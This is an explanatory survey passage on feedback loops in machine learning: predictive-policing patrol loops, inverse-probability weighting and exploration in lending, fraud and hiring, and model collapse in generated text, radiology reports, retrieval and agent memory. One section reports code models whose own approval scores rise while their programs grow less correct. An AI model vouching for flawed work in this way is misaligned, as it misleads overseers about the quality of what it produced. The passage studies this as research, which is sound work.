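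*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model it would reach if retrained on everyone's outcomes, even if its decisions change nobody's behaviour.

Missing outcomes are harder to notice in policing data than in lending data. A refused borrower has no outcome in the data, but an area without patrols still has a low count of recorded crimes, which looks like evidence of safety.

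### Two areas and one patrol officer

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to an urn of coloured balls. There are two areas, A and B, each with its own colour, and one officer. The balls stand for the crimes on record. Each day goes as follows:

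1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer comes across a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If there was a crime, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

An area's share of the balls is thus both the model's estimate of the area's share of crime and the area's chance of getting a patrol. The researchers wanted each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The set-up is generous to the police because it assumes that officers have no prejudices and find crime at exactly the true rate.

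If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a split that depends on the starting balls and on chance. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so collecting more data does not lead the model to the correct, even split.

If the true rates were 10% in A and 11% in B, and the officer divided 1,000 days equally, the records would gain about 50 crimes from A and 55 from B. B's share of the new records would be 52.4%, which is also its correct share of patrols. But these new records send the officer to B slightly more than half of the time, so B's share of the next records rises above 52.4%, which brings it even more patrols.

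In general, if *x* is B's share of the balls, its share of new balls is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

This is larger than *x* for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the urn cannot settle at any split between the two areas. It cannot settle at 0 either, because even a tiny share for B tends to grow. It can therefore settle only at 1, with every patrol in B.

That result describes the very long run, and with rates this close the records approach it extremely slowly. The odds in favour of B grow roughly with the eleventh root of the number of B's balls. For the odds to move from even to nine to one, B's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold. Over any period relevant to a police force, luck and the starting records would matter more than the one-point difference in crime.

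### The Oakland simulation

The drift is much faster when the rates differ more and the model forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues tested this with drug-crime data for Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for a 2016 simulation study. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, so the urn started with that many balls for each. Estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so a proportional split would give the first area 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrols converged to 100%.

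A second comparison used the area with 609 incidents and a randomly chosen one with seven. The latter had an estimated 2.36 incidents of drug use a day and should have received 39% of the patrols, but the urn again sent every patrol to the former.

These runs used only *discovered* incidents, the ones officers come across on patrol. Police also receive *reported* incidents from residents, which can come from an area that no officer visits. Accurate reports would remove most of the problem. When the researchers gave both kinds of incident equal weight and assumed that residents report crime at the true rate, the runaway feedback stopped, though the urn still settled at the wrong split. Their formula puts the first area's share at about 60% in the first comparison, where the correct share is 56.7%, and at about 66% in the second, where it is 61%.

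Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the risk of others nearby. With 180 days of training data, its allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run instead of converging to 100% as they did in the urn model.

### Discarding some of what the police find

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how heavily the police patrolled each area. Let *x* now be A's share of the patrols, and let λA and λB be the true crime rates. Police discover crimes in A at a rate of *x*λA and in B at a rate of (1 − *x*)λB.

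The repair is to discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to its area. The records then keep a share 1 − *x* of the discoveries from A and a share *x* of those from B:

- From A: *x* × λA × (1 − *x*)
- From B: (1 − *x*) × λB × *x*

Both lines contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which cancels in their ratio. This leaves the true ratio, λA to λB, regardless of where the patrols went.

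For example, suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrol days. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B, which leaves nine from each area.

This is a form of *inverse-probability weighting*, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. It weights each observation by one divided by the probability of making it. The 90 crimes in A each count for 1/0.9 and the 10 in B each count for 1/0.1, so both areas total 100. Random discarding gives the same ratio because it keeps records from A with probability 1 − *x* and records from B with probability *x*, which are the weights 1/*x* and 1/(1 − *x*) each multiplied by *x*(1 − *x*).

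Weighting makes better use of the data, since it keeps all 100 records where discarding leaves 18. But a police force can discard records without access to the software's internals. The form of discarding described above works only for two areas. With three or more, the chance of keeping a record has to be inversely proportional to its area's patrol share.

Reported incidents do not depend on patrols, so Ensign and colleagues filtered only the incidents that patrols discovered and counted every report in full. With this correction, the urn model of Oakland appeared to converge on the true rates. The simulated PredPol fluctuated around them but was still very noisy.

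The repair cannot help an area that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries to weight. It works almost as badly for an area they rarely visit. If an area gets 0.1% of the patrols, each crime found there counts as 1,000, so one chance discovery can swing the whole estimate.

The correction also fails if citizen reports are skewed. Two areas may each have 100 burglaries, but if victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the second will look half as dangerous wherever the patrols go. The police know where they sent their officers, but they cannot divide by the probability that a victim called because they do not know it.

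Such differences can arise at more than one stage. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) also points to differences in access to reporting channels and in how offices classify incidents. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, two prediction models both placed fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, regardless of the true crime rate.

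### What happened on real streets

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target boxes to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which. The analysis covers 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

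The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

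This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' choices did, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The model trained on public reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that using arrests or discretionary offences as inputs could give a worse result. The trial also compared single days, so it could not show whether patrols become more concentrated after years of retraining. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want independent research.

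*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses data from an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million people. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes on the map for officers to patrol. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes in the background, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare similar high-risk places with and without the instruction to patrol.

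Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30% in the boxes that officers received. Calls about gunfire rose, and traffic incidents probably did too, though the evidence is only suggestive. Which crimes a model trains on may therefore matter more than which algorithm it uses, because patrols lower some counts and raise others. A patrol reduces the next burglary count, so a model trained on burglaries moves the area down its list. Patrols also increase the count of offences that officers find themselves, which keeps the area on the list if the model trains on those offences.

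Jabri also found a widening racial gap in arrests, which the Los Angeles trial did not find. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. Without data on where officers went, Jabri could estimate only the effect of issuing a box, whether or not officers patrolled it.

The same gap limits what anyone can conclude from PredPol's output. *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), by the news site The Markup, reported persistent race and income disparities in 5.9 million predictions. But *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), from the same investigation, acknowledges that the reporters could not establish whether officers followed the predictions.

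A newer simulation suggests that real crime data make the loop less regular than in the urn model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing using Baltimore records and fed both reported and discovered crimes back into the system. PredPol was more accurate on average than ordinary hot-spot mapping in 87.5% of scenarios, and usually fairer between Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread over time in every scenario. With hot-spot mapping, that happened in 75% of scenarios when the maps used recent crimes and in 37.5% when they used a longer history.

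Racial bias sometimes faded and then seemed likely to return as reported crime moved between parts of the city. PredPol drifted mostly towards white neighbourhoods when all crime types were included, but towards Black neighbourhoods when only aggravated assaults were. None of these field studies followed one city's patrols and records long enough to show whether real feedback loops behave like this or like the urn model.

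### Letting some refusals through

Inverse-probability weighting requires every case to have some chance of its outcome being observed. *Deliberate exploration* creates that chance by accepting a small random share of the cases the model would refuse, as the shop might do with payments it would otherwise block.

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing so. It models an AI system that operators retrain "greedily", never trying an option just to learn about it. Users adapt to the system, and the prompting interface hides part of what they intend. In every version of the problem, retraining has some chance of getting stuck at an inferior outcome, even when the system's objective matches the users' own. In some versions, the system converges on an outcome worse than the one it started from.

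The lender's unlucky ten loans are a simple example of getting stuck. The chance of getting stuck can be very small, however, and the result does not show how often real systems do. Operators also can't count on users to explore for them. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), which studies people who learn from one another's choices, stresses the need for exploration even when individuals may explore for themselves.

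Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants for $1,000 loans, then approves a random 1%, or 100, of them. Each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $600. If 70 people repay and 30 default, the lender earns $7,000 and loses $18,000. The random approvals therefore have a net cost of $11,000, or $1.10 for each of the 10,000 applicants.

In return, the lender learns that about 70% of the people it refuses would repay, with a margin of error of nine points either way. It needs about 86% to break even, so refusing the group as a whole was right. But between 6,100 and 7,900 of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the ordinary records did not show this. If the model can learn to tell some of them apart from the rest, the information may be worth the $11,000.

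| Share let through | Loans made | Expected cost | Margin of error | Applicants each loan stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $1,100 | ±28 points | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $11,000 | ±9 points | 100 |
| 5% | 500 | $55,000 | ±4 points | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $110,000 | ±3 points | 10 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans. Estimates for small groups are even less certain. If 20 of the 100 borrowers are taxi drivers and 19 of them repay, that looks well above break-even, but a group with a true repayment rate of 80% would do at least as well 7% of the time. When wrong refusals are rare, a small sample may miss them altogether. If 2% of refusals are mistakes, a random sample of 100 refusals has a 13% chance of containing none.

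The choice has to be random. If loan officers picked the 100 most promising applicants, they would learn little about the other 9,900. With random selection, each loan can enter the next training set with a weight of 100.

### Fraud screening and hiring

The payment company Stripe has used this method for fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk Manapat gave while managing a product group there, describes a model that performs much worse after a year in use. Its developers retrained it on payments made while the previous version was already blocking fraud, so the data lacked the frauds that version had caught. The simplest remedy is to let through 5% of the payments the model would block and give each one a weight of 20.

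In Manapat's illustrative example, 100,000 payments score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The same sample therefore helps to evaluate the model as well as train it.

Letting through a uniform 5% of payments above the blocking threshold wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat's better version lets through many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores, within a monthly budget for deliberate losses. Each payment's weight is one divided by its probability of being let through, so the company has to log that probability when it makes the decision.

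This has a drawback, because a model's confident mistakes are among the cases it scores highest. Random correction helped to remove such mistakes in the experiments by Adam and colleagues, but a company that samples high scores very rarely will find few of them, and each will have a very large weight. It seems sensible to set a minimum sampling probability well above one in 10,000 if the budget allows.

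In hiring, exploration can be more selective than a lottery. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranked an applicant higher than another with the same prediction if the data held less information about that applicant.

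| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five points lower than the other algorithm's, but it still did far better than the recruiters. *Hiring as Exploration* also simulates changes in applicant quality and finds that exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively.

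The researchers tested these algorithms on old records rather than in live hiring. The records have outcomes only for applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, so the researchers estimated the rest by inverse-probability weighting. This works if recruiters did not act on information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they saw little beyond the résumé. Being hired also depends on whether the company liked the applicant, so an algorithm that predicts hiring well will reproduce any prejudice in the later interviews.

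### When random acceptance would be wrong

An exploratory interview takes a few hours, and a payment company can decide how much fraud it is willing to pay for. In other settings, the loss falls on people who never agreed to it. A court that released a random 1% of the defendants it considered dangerous would be experimenting on their neighbours, and a hospital cannot reverse a death. Loans are in between, because the applicant wanted the money but a default leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record. The $600 in the example does not include those harms.

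The law sometimes prevents a system's operators from experimenting to collect the missing outcomes. American mortgage lenders must make a good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, and a bank may not release a payment to a person under sanctions to see what happens. Police generally need grounds to search someone, so they cannot search people at random to improve a dataset. They can vary their patrol routes at random, which spreads a small burden across many people, while heavier monitoring of a flagged person concentrates the burden on that person.

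Exploration is easiest to defend where the operator itself bears the loss and can cap it. An operator may reasonably exclude the most dangerous cases from random selection, but their outcomes then have no chance of being observed. Weighting the observed cases can't represent the excluded ones, which should stay unlabeled.

An operator can often learn the correct answer for a case without accepting it. A shop can telephone the customer or ask for further proof of identity, and a lender can offer a smaller loan. The natural substitute for skewed crime reports is a survey that asks a random sample of residents whether they have been victims and whether they told the police. The Bogotá simulation used district figures of this kind.

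Differences between human decision-makers can also replace a lottery, so nobody has to be released just to collect data. Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to two judges. The lenient judge releases 80 out of 100, and 16 of them reoffend. The strict judge releases 60 out of 100, and nine of them reoffend. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released, the extra 20 releases account for the seven additional reoffenders, a rate of 35%.

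Li and colleagues used the same kind of accident, because the company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random and some screeners were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, those who scored highly on the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired. The method works only where decision-makers disagree, so it can't be used to study defendants whom every judge would detain.

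## Preventing decline when models train on generated text and images

A lender that has too little data on the people it refused can collect more by making a few more loans. Models that generate text or images create almost the opposite problem, which is too much data. Their output costs little to produce and is plentiful. It ends up on web pages and in medical records, and the next model may train on it as if people had made it. Each item can look good on its own while the collection as a whole loses variety.

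Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this decline *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that indiscriminate training on generated data causes irreversible defects, in which rare cases, the "tails" of the original data, disappear. They showed this effect in language models and in two simpler kinds of model, one of which describes data as a mixture of bell curves.

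### A bell curve that learns from itself

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a spread (standard deviation) of 10 cm. A very simple generative model calculates the mean and spread of 100 people's heights, then draws new heights at random from the bell curve with those two values. The next version calculates its mean and spread only from 100 heights that the previous version generated, then generates 100 more for the version after it.

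The average of 100 heights typically differs from the true mean by about 1 cm. Each version estimates the previous version's mean instead of the true one, so the errors accumulate and the curve drifts.

The estimated spread is typically off by about 7%, and these errors compound. A fall of 7% followed by a rise of 7% leaves the spread half a percent lower, and the usual formula also slightly underestimates the spread, so the curve tends to narrow over many rounds. The table holds the mean at 170 cm to isolate this effect.

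| Rounds of retraining | Typical spread | Share taller than 180 cm | Share taller than 190 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 16% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 7.8 cm | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 6.0 cm | 5% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 3.6 cm | 0.3% | Practically none |

After 100 rounds, people over 180 cm are about a third as common as they should be, and people over 190 cm only a fiftieth. Rare values vanish first because their frequency depends much more on the width of the curve.

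A rare word can disappear in a single round of retraining. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. For a word that makes up 10%, the chance is less than one in 30,000. If a model learns word frequencies only from a sample that lacks a word, it will never produce that word, and later versions trained only on generated text cannot recover it.

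Generation settings can speed up the loss of less likely words. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point to low "temperature", a setting that makes likely words even likelier. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and should pick one of them 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, it picks that word about 4% of the time. If the next version learns the 4% and generates at the same setting, the word's share falls to about 1%. A larger sample does not help, because this error isn't due to chance.

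### Replacing the earlier data or keeping it

The bell-curve loop uses *replacement*, in which each round trains only on the latest output. Under *accumulation*, developers keep all the earlier data, including the real data, and add the new output to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The squared error grows by about the same amount every round under replacement, but under accumulation it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first-round error.

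*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same constant for estimating a mean, where the derivation is easier to follow. Suppose the spread of the heights stays fixed, and call the expected squared error of one batch's average one unit. In round *t*, the model generates a new batch around its current estimate, and the developer averages all *t* batches. The new batch is 1/*t* of the data, so its random error moves the estimate by 1/*t* of that error. This adds 1/*t*² units of expected squared error, and the total approaches 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

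| Data used in round *t* | Error added in round *t* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, always one batch | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, but *t* batches of it | 1/*t* | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data plus one new batch | 1/*t*² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the middle row, the developer discards old data but generates more each time, a compromise that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered. The error grows slowly but without limit.

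Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't make the generated data useful. A developer who used only the first batch of real heights would keep an error of one unit, which Amin and colleagues point out is lower than the error from averaging all the batches. A hundred batches of real heights would have reduced the error to 0.01.

When data accumulates, the share of real data still falls towards zero, because only the first batch is real. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) uses this to correct a common misreading of an earlier theorem. The theorem shows that, given some other conditions, a lasting share of real data is enough to stop the error from growing forever, but not that it is necessary.

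Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies the term when extra data stops reducing the error, and proves that even a small fixed share of poor generated data can cause this. If 10% of the recorded heights come from a source that is 5 cm too high, the average ends up 0.5 cm too high however many heights the developer collects. Cutting the share to 1% reduces the bias to 0.05 cm, but the bias approaches zero only as the share of bad data does.

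*Model non-collapse* (2025) seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*. It studies a model that estimates how often each of several possible values occurs, and shows that a constant share of real samples prevents collapse in every accepted sense of the term. But the two papers make different assumptions about the source of the generated data. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the source's error stays constant, while in *Model non-collapse* the data come from successive estimates, so they improve as real samples arrive. A developer who reuses a fixed set of text generated by a poor older model is closer to the case in *Strong Model Collapse*.

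### How much fresh real data is enough

Amin and colleagues calculate how quickly the error falls when every new batch mixes real and generated examples that the developer can't tell apart. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error in estimating a mean falls at the same rate as with clean data, apart from a constant factor, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the error. Halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about four if three quarters of each batch is generated, and by about 32 if 90% is generated.

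Errors are harder to correct in classification, where some of the labels come from the previous model and the rest are correct. Ordinary training picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far. Amin and colleagues prove that it can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models. When the previous model gets a type of case wrong, most of the new labels for that type are also wrong, so training tends to keep the mistake. Amin and colleagues also construct algorithms that learn the correct answer at any level of contamination, but their proof doesn't account for how much computation these would need.

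Models also train on one another's output. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study networks in which each model learns from real data and from other models' output. They prove that the network settles near a stable point if the generated share of the training data is small enough. The more strongly the models influence one another, the smaller that share has to be. Training on shared output also makes the models more alike. Experiments on an artificial dataset and on small photographs agreed with the theory, but they do not show what percentage of generated data would be safe on the web.

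### Choosing which generated data to keep

Leading models are trained partly on generated data, and they keep improving. Wei and colleagues give some older examples. The language model Orca learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Phi-3 learned from text by larger models, and the image generator DALL·E 3 learned from captions that a separate model had rewritten. In each case, the generated data added something the new model did not already have. The bell-curve loop adds nothing new, and it keeps every height it generates, good or bad.

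Selection can also make a model's own output useful for training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. In 20 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once. If a program can recognise correct solutions, the developer can train the model only on those. This works because answers are often much easier to check than to find.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyze the effect of checking generated data in linear regression. A model trained on real data generates answers with some random noise, a checker with access to the truth accepts those within a set distance of it, and the model trains on the accepted answers. They show that repeating this with a tight enough check shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor each round.

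To illustrate their result, suppose the true answer is 100, the model's estimate is 104, and its generated answers scatter around 104 with a spread of 10. The checker accepts answers between 98 and 102. About 15% pass, and their average is 100.05, so nearly all of the error is gone. If the spread is only 1, just 2% pass, and their average is 101.6. When a model's answers are nearly all the same, the checker has few better ones to select. This is why Sheen and Zhou find that some extra randomness can help, although too much makes the result worse.

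When developers updated only some of a model's parameters, a common way to save computing, tightening the check reduced the error at first but then increased it. Fewer answers passed, and the parameters that stayed fixed kept their old errors.

The main limit of this theory is that it assumes a perfect checker. A checker that mistakenly used 103 as the true answer would pull the model to about 103 just as efficiently. Practical checkers compare a final answer with a known one, run a program, or use another model's judgment, and these methods vary in reliability. Still, Sheen and Zhou cite experiments in which a checked subset of generated data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

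### Code models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested weaker checks on models that write programs. In each round, a model generated a pool of code, a review policy filtered it, and the model trained on 5,000 of the resulting samples. One policy accepted everything. Others used outside checks, such as whether the code compiled or met fixed quality rules. The rest used the model itself as the reviewer, based on either how predictable the code was to the model or a yes-or-no score it gave.

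Every policy left the models worse at programming than they were at the start. The outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but they let many wrong programs through because a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. The checks were also automatic stand-ins for human review, so the experiment doesn't show what careful human reviewers would achieve.

Models that reviewed their own outputs sometimes seemed to filter them well at first, then stopped filtering. In the clearest case, the model's approval scores rose while its programs became less correct. Suppose 60% of the generated programs are correct. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones produces a training set that is 82% correct. If the reviewer later accepts 95% of both, the training set is only 60% correct, the same as without review. Song and colleagues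 prove that self-review has no effect once the model accepts whatever it tends to write.

### Radiology reports written from generated reports

The most detailed medical study of model collapse is *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). In its largest experiment, GPT-2 trained on 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital and then generated an equal number. The next version trained only on the generated reports, and so on for four generations. Each version started from the original GPT-2, so the decline came from the data, not from accumulated training.

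The vocabulary of the reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. In the fourth generation, the researchers' sample contained no reports of a mass, a nodule or a fracture. GPT-2 wrote at a temperature of 0.7 and chose each word from at most 50 candidates, so these settings probably caused some of this loss.

Vocabulary size alone would be a poor warning sign of decline. When the researchers repeated the loop with a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Much of the growth came from irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

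A separate experiment used a model that writes reports from images. Every generation was trained on 9,781 real chest X-rays, but only with reports generated by the previous generation. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of the model's reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Real images did not prevent the decline because the model was trained to match the generated text.

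Some of the figures conflict. The paper reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the model identified a collapsed lung in 95% of all images while calling 95% of them normal. This might be because the count included the phrase "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). The overall decline is too large to depend on such a miscount, but the figures for single conditions should be treated with caution.

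Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the content from a model trained on real summaries, 65% in the next generation and about 88% in the two after that. So the system was far from usable even before it trained on its own output.

He and colleagues then tested three remedies: mixing in real data, generating more data, and filtering. For text, they used GPT-2 again with 5,000 reports per generation. The table gives the results after four generations. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At the start, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 and the vocabulary was 6,025 words.

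| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Words in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |

Real data made by far the largest difference to perplexity, which fell to 6.8 when the share of real data was raised to 50% and to 6.2 at 75%. Generating more reports made results worse.

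The filter used another language model to compare reports. It kept the 75% of generated reports that most resembled real ones, and favoured unusual reports among the real data. The abstract's claim that filtering combined with real data effectively preserves diversity is too strong for text, since 93 words is less than 2% of the original vocabulary. The claim fits the image experiments better, where filtering with 25% real data improved image quality by 40% and nearly matched the results of using 50% real data without a filter.

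### How far this is from a hospital

Total replacement would require a hospital, or a company that trains models on the hospital's records, to discard every human-written report and stop doctors from correcting the generated ones. He et al. describe their loop as controlled and accelerated, and say that real contamination may happen more gradually. They cite figures showing that 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024, but these figures include hospitals with any use and don't measure how much of the text was generated.

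Suppose a hospital has ten years of human-written reports and a model starts drafting half of the new ones. After two years, if the volume stays the same, generated reports make up about 8% of the archive. But a developer who trains only on the past year's reports gets a dataset that is half generated. The choice of training window could therefore matter more than how quickly the hospital adopts the technology, much as it did for false labels in the intensive-care simulations.

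A generated draft can also lose information before any model retrains on it. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways. Short summaries for the patient's record lost 51% of the clinical terms and, where the original expressed uncertainty, an average of 44% of the words expressing it. For example, a doctor's "cannot exclude early pneumonia" might become "no acute findings".

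Summaries lost 48% of the terms in reports with rare conditions and 52% in reports with only common ones, although Ansari had expected greater losses for rare conditions. None of nine such comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Many reports in the rare group also mentioned common conditions, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

This result is consistent with the loss of rare findings in the radiology loop. A model rewriting a report only has to keep a rare condition that is already in the text. In the loop, GPT-2 wrote new reports that were not based on any patient, so a finding could appear only as often as the model had learned to produce it. Ansari also attributes the result partly to measuring a single step. The result means that a hospital checking only rare conditions could miss a substantial loss of detail across all reports.

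Two of the rewriting tasks simulated how developers tidy up reports for training. These versions kept more of the clinical terms but matched the X-rays less well. The originals scored 0.361 for similarity between text and image, the short summaries 0.336, and the two tidied versions 0.196 and 0.212. Part of the drop may be because the tidied reports were about four times as long and the scoring model processes only the beginning of a long text.

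### Search results that a model wrote itself

A system can repeat its own output without retraining. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a language model searches for documents and uses them to answer a question. If someone publishes an article that the model wrote, the model may later find it and treat it as a source.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with 1,019 questions. The model answered each question ten times from real web pages. They then had it expand one or more of its answers into articles, added the articles to its sources, and asked again. They counted a question as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things or, for questions without a list of names, if every sampled pair of answers had the same meaning. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. In a control run without the model's own articles, the answers did not collapse.

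One study used GPT-5.2 Chat to compare three designs on 101 questions that ask for names, such as those of the best restaurants in a city, and 57 that ask for general advice.

| What happened in each round | Name questions collapsed at the end | Advice questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The model's articles replaced every source | 88% | 91% |
| One article replaced one original source | 88% | 95% |
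| One article joined a pool that the model searched | 77% | 75% |

The name questions give the clearer comparison because only 2% to 3% of them met the definition at the start, compared with 21% to 32% of the advice questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions when sources changed one at a time.

Replacing a single source with the model's own article collapsed 23% of the name questions, compared with 29% when its articles replaced all the sources. The models cited their own articles 39% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the gap was still 38% to 13%. Druck and Smith think the model has a bias towards its own writing, but they could not tell whether the style or the content causes it.

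Chance partly determined which names survived. In one run of a question about the best Twitch streamers, a name that had appeared in half of the answers ended up in all of them, while another frequent name disappeared. Nine runs of the same question ended with different names. Names that appeared in few answers at first were the most likely to disappear, as in the bell-curve example, but 7% to 10% of those that had appeared in every answer disappeared too.

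These results measure how much the answers agree, not their accuracy. The simulations added no new human writing, and two of the three designs forced the model to read its own articles, so the 79.6% figure is not an estimate for the web. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-generated pages, searching for more varied sources or instructing the model to favour variety, but tested none of these. Filtering would be hard because a detector that misses even one of the model's own articles may fail to prevent collapse.

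### Agents that remember their mistakes

The feedback loop is shorter in an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps and may keep a memory of earlier ones. Because the agent writes this memory itself, its output can become its input without first being published.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents closely imitate a stored example when the new task resembles the old one. This helps if the example is correct, but if it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may save the result as another example. The researchers compared four rules for what to store, using agents that answered questions about health records and planned routes for a self-driving car.

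| What the agent stored | Correct answers on health records | Successful driving plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Tasks that a language model judged correct | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Tasks whose results matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Agents that stored every record did worse than agents that added none. On the health-record tasks, strict selection tripled the score with fewer than half as many records. Selection by a language-model judge also helped a lot on those tasks, but in driving the agent would have done better with its starting examples alone. The strict rule had access to the true answers, which a working agent usually lacks, so its scores are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how such an agent would perform.

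Many agents also store general rules that they infer from past tasks, and a bad rule can return after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this happens. When an agent follows a bad rule, its actions go into the record of the task. Deleting the rule leaves that record in place, so the agent can later infer the same rule from it again.

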